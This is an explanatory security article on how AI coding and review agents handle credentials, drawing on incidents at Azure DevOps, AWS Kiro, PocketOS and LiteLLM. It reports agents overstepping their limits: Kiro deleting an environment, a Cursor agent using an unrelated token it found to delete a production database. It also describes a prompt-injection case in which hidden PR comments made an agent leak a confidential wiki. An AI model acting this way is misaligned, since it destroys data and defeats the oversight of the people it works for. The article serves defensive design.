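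The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Manifold in which a contributor to one project hid instructions in a proposed code change, in a comment invisible on the web page. When a reviewer asked an agent to examine the change, the agent started a pipeline in another project, read a confidential wiki page and posted its contents where the contributor could read them. The agent had the reviewer's permissions, which allowed every call it made. The test assumed that the agent could run tools without asking. A log that identified only the account would be misleading, because all three actions would appear to be the reviewer's.

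Giving each agent its own identity, as with separate roles, removes much of this confusion. But the log should still name the person who chose the task, because they can explain it. OAuth's token exchange standard supports this with an `act` field, which identifies the party acting for the user. If the developer's own login is still available on the same machine, though, an agent can use it and appear in the log as the developer.

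### Alerts for agents

Four alerts suit agents particularly well because they depend on an agent's role and task:

| Alert | Example | Possible false alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of a secret | The backup role requests the billing password for the first time | A new kind of job | Hold the request for approval |
| Repeated denials | The broker refuses one agent three different secrets in a minute | Several mistakes in a new configuration | Suspend the agent |
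| Use outside a task | An agent uses a password after its task has closed | Somebody closed the task early | Refuse the request |
| Use of a decoy | An agent tries a fake key that no task requires | A security scanner testing every key | Suspend the agent and investigate |

An alert for denials might have missed the Azure intrusion, because the reported Key Vault failures came from a wrong API version, not a lack of permission. The rule should therefore cover unusual errors as well. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft similarly advises defenders to watch for failed attempts followed by a different method. An alert on those failures would have come at most about 28 seconds before the successful requests, so most of the responses in the table are automatic.

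It is better to block the use of a secret outside a task than to detect it afterward. A broker that knows which tasks are open can check that the request belongs to one before it supplies the credential, and the alert then reports a refusal. Eurasia Review similarly argues for enforcing access decisions where the data is, without waiting for investigators to identify a threat.

According to @IT, Microsoft considers bursts of traffic at machine speed the most reliable sign of ARTEX. This sign is less useful for spotting a compromised agent in a company whose own agents also work at machine speed. It may become less useful elsewhere too. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects that future attack frameworks may put more effort into stealth.

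An alert also has to be rare enough for people to take it seriously. If agents use secrets 10,000 times a day and a rule wrongly flags 0.1% of those uses, it produces ten false alarms a day. Decoys produce far fewer because ordinary work never touches them.

### What logs cannot show

Logs don't record intent. In Manifold's test, each call could have belonged to a legitimate review, and only the hidden comment explained why the agent made them together. An investigator would need the session history to find that comment, but the history may contain secrets and customer data, so it needs stricter access rules than the audit log. Even with the full history, a model's explanation of its actions may be wrong, because it is just more generated text.

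Logs also miss access through any route that does not write to them. After a flaw exposed secrets in some versions of Azure API Management, a service that controls access to companies' APIs, administrators wanted to know whether anyone had read theirs. *Hunting the APIM Classic compromise with the logs you have* (TobyG, 2026) explains that most customers cannot tell from their logs, because the attackers' most likely route left no entries in them. For those customers, an empty search result is not evidence that their secrets are safe.

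Access logs also don't necessarily show how an attacker got a credential. In the Azure case where discovery lasted 15.5 hours, Microsoft found one service principal's client secret in a public GitHub issue but could not confirm that the attacker got it there.

A secret store can log the release of a value, but not the copies made afterwards. If an agent prints a password into its context window, the store's log still shows only one authorised fetch. The log of the service that accepts the password may show a login with a copy, but only after somebody has used it. The owner should therefore rotate any secret that an agent has printed, even if every later record looks normal.

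## Infrastructure incidents: what hiding credentials would and would not have prevented

The Azure intruder started with a leaked client secret. In two other incidents, one AI agent took down an AWS service and another deleted a company's production database, but no outsider is known to have obtained a credential in either case. The compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models, involved large-scale credential theft. Many companies use LiteLLM as a broker because it can hold the keys to many models in one place.

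### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

In December 2025, customers in one of AWS's two mainland China regions lost access to Cost Explorer, which tracks AWS spending. According to Docker, the Financial Times reported on 20 February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and put the interruption at 13 hours. One of the four said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Kiro then chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*.

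Amazon disputes the emphasis, blaming a misconfigured role and saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It calls the event extremely limited and says no customer contacted it about the interruption. However, Amazon concedes that AI tools were involved, calling this "a coincidence" in a statement quoted by The Decoder.

Amazon is right that the role would have let any tool delete the environment. But an ordinary script does so only if somebody has written that step into it, whereas Kiro apparently chose the step itself. An overly broad role is therefore more dangerous when an agent uses it.

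The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which the Financial Times linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. On its website, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while the statement in The Decoder says only that it did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both could be true if the incident affected an internal system. There is too little detail to conclude anything more.

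Nobody has reported that Kiro read or leaked a secret, so secret references would probably have made no difference. A narrower role would very likely have prevented the outage, and Amazon's explanation supports this. An agent that could repair the environment but not delete it would have had to stop or ask for help.

According to Briefly, Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports Amazon's statement that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. An approval step inside the tool is easy to skip if the tool's account can act without it. AWS could have made the deletion operation itself refuse any request that lacked proof of both sign-offs.

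Logging would not have prevented the outage, though it might have settled part of the dispute if Kiro had an identity separate from the engineer's.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. This is sensible, but a colleague who approves access for a repair has not necessarily approved every command the agent will run.

### PocketOS: a token for domain names deletes a database

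PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove domain names at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent used the token to send a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

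PocketOS also lost access to its recent backups. The newest one it could restore was three months old, so on Saturday morning rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

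It eventually did, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. His post confirms the most important facts, including the token on disk, the request and the immediate deletion. Why the agent deleted the database is less certain. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot.

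Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens have no scopes and are all "effectively root", meaning that they permit everything. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. He lists these kinds of access:

| Kind of access | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account token, which PocketOS used | Every workspace the user belongs to |
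| Workspace token | One workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth | Whatever the user has granted to an outside application |

Abdelwahab is right that a project token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But PocketOS presumably needed the token for its production domain names, and Abdelwahab does not describe a project token that can change domain names but not delete volumes. So Crane's complaint that he could not limit a token to certain operations seems largely justified.

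The standard controls would have had these effects:

| Control | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Secret reference instead of the token | Only if the broker also refused `volumeDelete` |
| Narrower role | Yes, if it excluded deletion in production |
| Failing closed | Yes, if the agent had no other credential to find |
| Logging | No, because nobody could have responded within nine seconds |
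| Human approval | Yes, if the API required it and the reviewer could see that the volume was in production |

For the incident in the first row, suppose the file had contained a reference such as `prod/railway/domains-token` instead of the token. The agent could not have copied the token's value, but it could still have sent the same request through a broker that checks only the host. A broker that lets this role use the token only for domain names would have blocked the request.

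A sandbox containing only the staging project's files would also have helped, since the agent found the token in a file it did not need. Written rules did not help. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, but that rule did not strictly cover a request to a hosting company, and even a better-worded rule would have worked only if the model followed it.

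### The confused deputy problem

In both incidents, the service accepted a valid credential and carried out the request. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from a deployment script. Authentication worked, but it could not establish whether anyone wanted the database deleted.

The confused deputy problem arises when a component with valid authority is led to use it for the wrong purpose. In Norman Hardy's example, a compiler overwrote billing records. Nobody had stolen anything, so a stronger password would not have helped.

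Kiro and Cursor fit this description only loosely, because no outsider is known to have directed either agent. Kiro had an engineer's authority for a repair and used it to delete an environment. Cursor fits less clearly because it took a token nobody had given it for the task. However, it could read the file containing the token, and it used that ability for a purpose its user had not intended.

A prompt injection could have caused the same deletion as the PocketOS incident. Suppose an attacker had written an instruction into a staging log, falsely claiming that deleting the volume would repair the credential mismatch. The attacker would not have needed to see the token, because the agent would have used it to send the same request. Nothing in that request would have let Railway distinguish the attack from the accident.

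The usual remedy is to tie the agent's authority to its task, as CapSeal does with its handles. A handle for staging would not have worked on a production volume, even if the agent had mistaken it for a staging volume. This protects the volume only if the agent cannot obtain broader authority elsewhere on the machine.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

Developers run LiteLLM as a gateway and also install it as a library in their own programs, often from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

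On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions there. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain the cause in *Security Townhall Updates* as they understood it three days later:

1. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy, a security scanner, without fixing which version to use. It therefore picked up a version that attackers had already compromised.
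2. The scanner ran in the same environment as the steps that publish new releases. The publishing keys were in environment variables, so the malicious scanner could read them.
3. The attackers used a stolen key to upload their own packages to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these uploads appear to have bypassed the company's normal release process.
4. On computers that installed the packages, the malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that did not belong to LiteLLM.

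PyPI (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy and reports that attackers published malicious versions of another package, telnyx, in the same way.

One of the malicious LiteLLM versions included a type of file that Python can run whenever it starts, so a developer could trigger it without using LiteLLM. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) says PyPI quarantined them at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload at 10:39. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check, and an investigator should use that longer period.

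The total loss is hard to establish. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of affected firms (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). Reports that the attackers also obtained datasets belonging to Mercor's customers were unconfirmed when Fortune (2026) covered the breach.

In August, the security firm Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 files, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Of these, 118,829 held data from automated build machines, linked to 2,488 business domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed 434,000 build pipelines, but this may be a count of files, since it nearly matches the archive's total. Corgea (2026), a security vendor, cautions that the data does not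 show that LiteLLM was the only source. A related count of 78,330 secrets covers 19 to 24 March, but the malicious LiteLLM packages did not appear until 24 March.

The controls have to be considered separately for LiteLLM and for the companies that installed its package:

| Control | At LiteLLM | At a company that installed the package |
|---|---|---|
| Secret references | Help if only the publishing step can fetch the key | Protect keys held by a broker on another machine |
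| Narrower roles | Keep the scanner away from publishing keys | Limit what each stolen key permits |
| Failing closed | Stops the build if the scanner is not the approved version | Stops the installation of an unapproved version |
| Logging | Helps identify the stolen key | Helps find which stolen keys somebody used |
| Human approval | Helps only if PyPI requires it for each release | Helps if somebody examines new versions before installation |

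If a company ran its agents and its broker on separate machines, the malware on an agent's machine would have found only secret references or placeholders. Secret references would not have helped if the malicious package was the broker, because the broker needs the real keys.

LiteLLM says that customers running its official Docker image were safe because the image pinned the versions of its dependencies and did not use the compromised packages.

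### The second compromise

After March, LiteLLM rotated its keys, separated the stages of its build, and began moving to short-lived publishing credentials. It also began signing its Docker images so that customers could confirm their origin. These were reasonable responses to the theft of a long-lived key.

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0, this time to the company's container registries as well as PyPI. It again contained credential-stealing malware. LiteLLM (2026) states that the attacker had to defeat several independent controls and that the March improvements did not prevent the attack. Customers of its private enterprise release were unaffected.

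In March, the attackers used a stolen key to upload packages from outside the release process. In October, the release process itself published the malicious release for them, much as Adobe's signing service had signed malicious programs in 2012. A short-lived publishing credential offers little protection if the attacker controls the pipeline that receives it. A customer who checked the signature would probably have accepted the malicious release, since a signature shows which key signed a file, not whether the file is safe. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, which leaves one less thing to steal, but a compromised pipeline might still be able to sign a malicious release.

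### When the broker holds everyone's keys

Two other LiteLLM problems in 2026 show how a gateway can expose credentials without a malicious package. In March, LiteLLM disclosed that some customers' custom safety checks caused it to log complete requests. The logs could include `Authorization` headers with plaintext API keys. Administrators could read these keys in spending records, as could anyone with access to the company's monitoring system, where the keys also appeared.

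The other was a flaw in the code that checks callers' keys. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, explains that attackers could insert database commands into this check and then read, and possibly change, the gateway's database. Attackers began exploiting the flaw at the end of April, days after it became public. A month earlier, Dholakia and Jaff had reported that they had so far found no way to attack the gateway without authentication.

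Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, had an earlier incident of this kind in 2024. Its Spaces service runs developers' applications and can store the secrets those applications need. The *Space secrets leak disclosure* reports unauthorised access to Spaces and a suspicion that someone had obtained some of these secrets. TechTarget noted that the company didn't say how many users were affected.

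Hugging Face discovered the break-in and revoked some of its own tokens that were among the stored secrets, but it could not revoke keys that users had obtained from other providers. It therefore recommended that users replace any key or token, which left much of the repair to them.

The company also made access easier to trace by removing tokens shared by whole organisations, and it added a key management service for Spaces secrets. The service protects the secrets from a thief who copies only the database, but gives less protection against an intruder who controls a server with permission to request decryption.

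Suppose a company has 50 agents, each with its own API key on its own machine, and each machine has a 2% chance of a break-in each year. The company should expect to lose 50 × 0.02 = 1 key a year. If it moves all 50 keys to a well-protected broker with a 0.5% chance of a break-in each year, the expected loss falls to 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 keys a year. But the yearly chance of losing all 50 keys at once rises to 0.5%, from practically zero when the keys were on separate machines that fail independently.

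The broker is better on average but worse in the rare bad year. If one key can delete a production database, the company may care more about the bad year. But separate machines can also be compromised together. If all 50 had installed the malicious LiteLLM package on the same morning, the company would have lost every key even without a broker.

The calculation also counts only stolen keys, and leaves out the over-privileged access that Corvic's researchers rated as the highest remaining risk.

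### Approval for destructive actions

Crane wants services to require confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the action by text message or email. Typing the name would not be enough, because an agent can look it up. Approval by text message or email is better if the agent has no access to the phone or inbox.

The service or broker that performs the action should enforce the approval, because an approval prompt in Cursor would not stop another program with the same token from calling Railway's API. Railway's built-in agent stages destructive changes for a person to review, but the agent at PocketOS did not go through it.

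The reviewer also needs enough information to notice a mistake. The request to Railway contained only a volume's identifier, beginning `3d2c42fb`, which would mean little to most people. A more useful approval request might look like this invented one:

```
action:       delete volume 3d2c42fb
environment:  production
in use by:    reservations database, last write 12 seconds ago
backup:       newest separate copy is 9 hours old
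requested by: coding agent, task "fix staging credentials"
```

The conflict between a production volume and a staging task is now easy to see. The platform should fill in these fields from its own records, because the agent apparently misidentified the volume as part of staging and might describe it that way.

Approval takes time and attention. If an agent makes 500 changes a week and every one needs approval, people will soon stop reading the requests. If approval is required only for changes that destroy something hard to replace, and there are five of those a week, the reviewer gets about one request each working day. The company also needs somebody to answer at night, or the agent has to wait until morning.

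Deciding what counts as destructive is the difficult part. Deleting a volume obviously does, but shortening how long backups are kept can also destroy data. An agent connected directly to a database can delete a table without calling the hosting company's API. Railway could not ask for approval in that case, so the database account needs its own limits.

### Deletion delays and separate backups

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, while its API deleted the volume immediately. Railway knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted through the API on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS lost its database, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

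The API now has the same 48-hour delay, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The delay is probably the most practical of the changes, because it works even if the token is too broad, the agent is mistaken and nobody reviews the request. It also costs little, mainly two more days of storage. A company that has to erase personal data quickly may need a faster route, which should require approval.

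A delay helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but many companies have nobody at work on a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the 48-hour delay ends at 4 p.m. on Sunday. The service should alert a person as soon as the countdown starts, and the token should not let the agent shorten the delay.

Abdelwahab says the change means the issue "can't happen moving forward". That is fair for immediate volume deletion through the API, but an agent with an account token could still do other damage. His claim that Railway's MCP server makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is also too strong. The server is an improvement because it offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on disk, but an agent that finds an older token elsewhere can still call the API directly.

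Backups protect against deletions that nobody notices in time and against damage inside a database. Crane says Railway stored volume backups in the same volume, and quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab instead describes a deletion that spread to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Either way, one request cut off the customer's access to both the data and the backups.

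Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Customers should not rely on these alone, since PocketOS waited more than a day without knowing whether it would get its data back. It is safer to keep a copy in a different account, with a credential that no agent can use.

The frequency of backups determines how much a company can lose. Railway's *Backups* offers these schedules:

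| Schedule | Most recent data at risk | How long Railway keeps each backup |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 24 hours | 6 days |
| Weekly | 7 days | 27 days |
| Monthly | 30 days | 89 days |

A company can keep daily backups to recover from recent mistakes and monthly backups to recover from damage that nobody notices for weeks. It has to pay for the storage, and it has to practise restoring the data because an untested backup may be incomplete. A backup would have done little for Cost Explorer's users, who mainly needed the service to work again.

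### Isolating the broker

A company can limit the damage from a compromised broker by running several. For example, one broker could hold the staging keys and another the production keys, on separate machines with separate administrators. An intruder in the staging broker would then get no production keys. But every additional broker needs monitoring, updates and backups, and brokers running the same software share its flaws.

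LiteLLM similarly split its build process into separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. This addresses the March attack, in which a scanner could read publishing keys it did not need.

Network rules would also have limited the theft in March. A model gateway normally contacts only a few providers. If its firewall had allowed only those providers' exact hosts, the malware could not have sent the data it collected to `models.litellm.cloud`. The administrator would have to update the allowed hosts whenever the company adopted a new provider, but that is little work to protect a machine that holds so many keys.

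Deciding how soon to install updates is harder. LiteLLM now plans to wait before adopting new versions of other companies' packages, so that researchers have time to find malicious code. A company that waited before installing LiteLLM's own releases would have avoided the March and October packages, but it might have delayed the fix for the April flaw, which attackers exploited within days. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine updates and have a person review urgent security fixes immediately.

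### Rotating everything at once

LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised. This was the right advice, because the malware collected whatever it found and the owner could not be sure what it had missed. But if a gateway holds 200 secrets and each takes ten minutes to replace by hand, one person needs more than 33 hours to replace them all, far longer than the five minutes the Azure intruder needed.

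A central broker makes replacing credentials easier, because agents that use references to them need no changes. Scripts can create new keys and revoke the old ones at providers that support it. The company should first replace credentials that can delete data or create other credentials, and replace keys for reading public data last.

If the new keys go back onto a compromised machine, the malware will collect them too, so the owner has to build a clean broker before loading them. If there is no time to build one first, the owner can revoke the most dangerous keys immediately and accept an outage. Dholakia and Jaff paused LiteLLM's releases while they rotated keys and checked the code, and a clean version appeared on 30 March, six days after the attack.

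Fast rotation can cause failures, since a program that still has the old credential loses access. Companies can find such programs by practicing rotation on a few harmless keys. Rotation also cannot recover data that a thief has already copied. It would not have prevented the Kiro or Cursor deletions, because a new token with the same permissions would have allowed them too.
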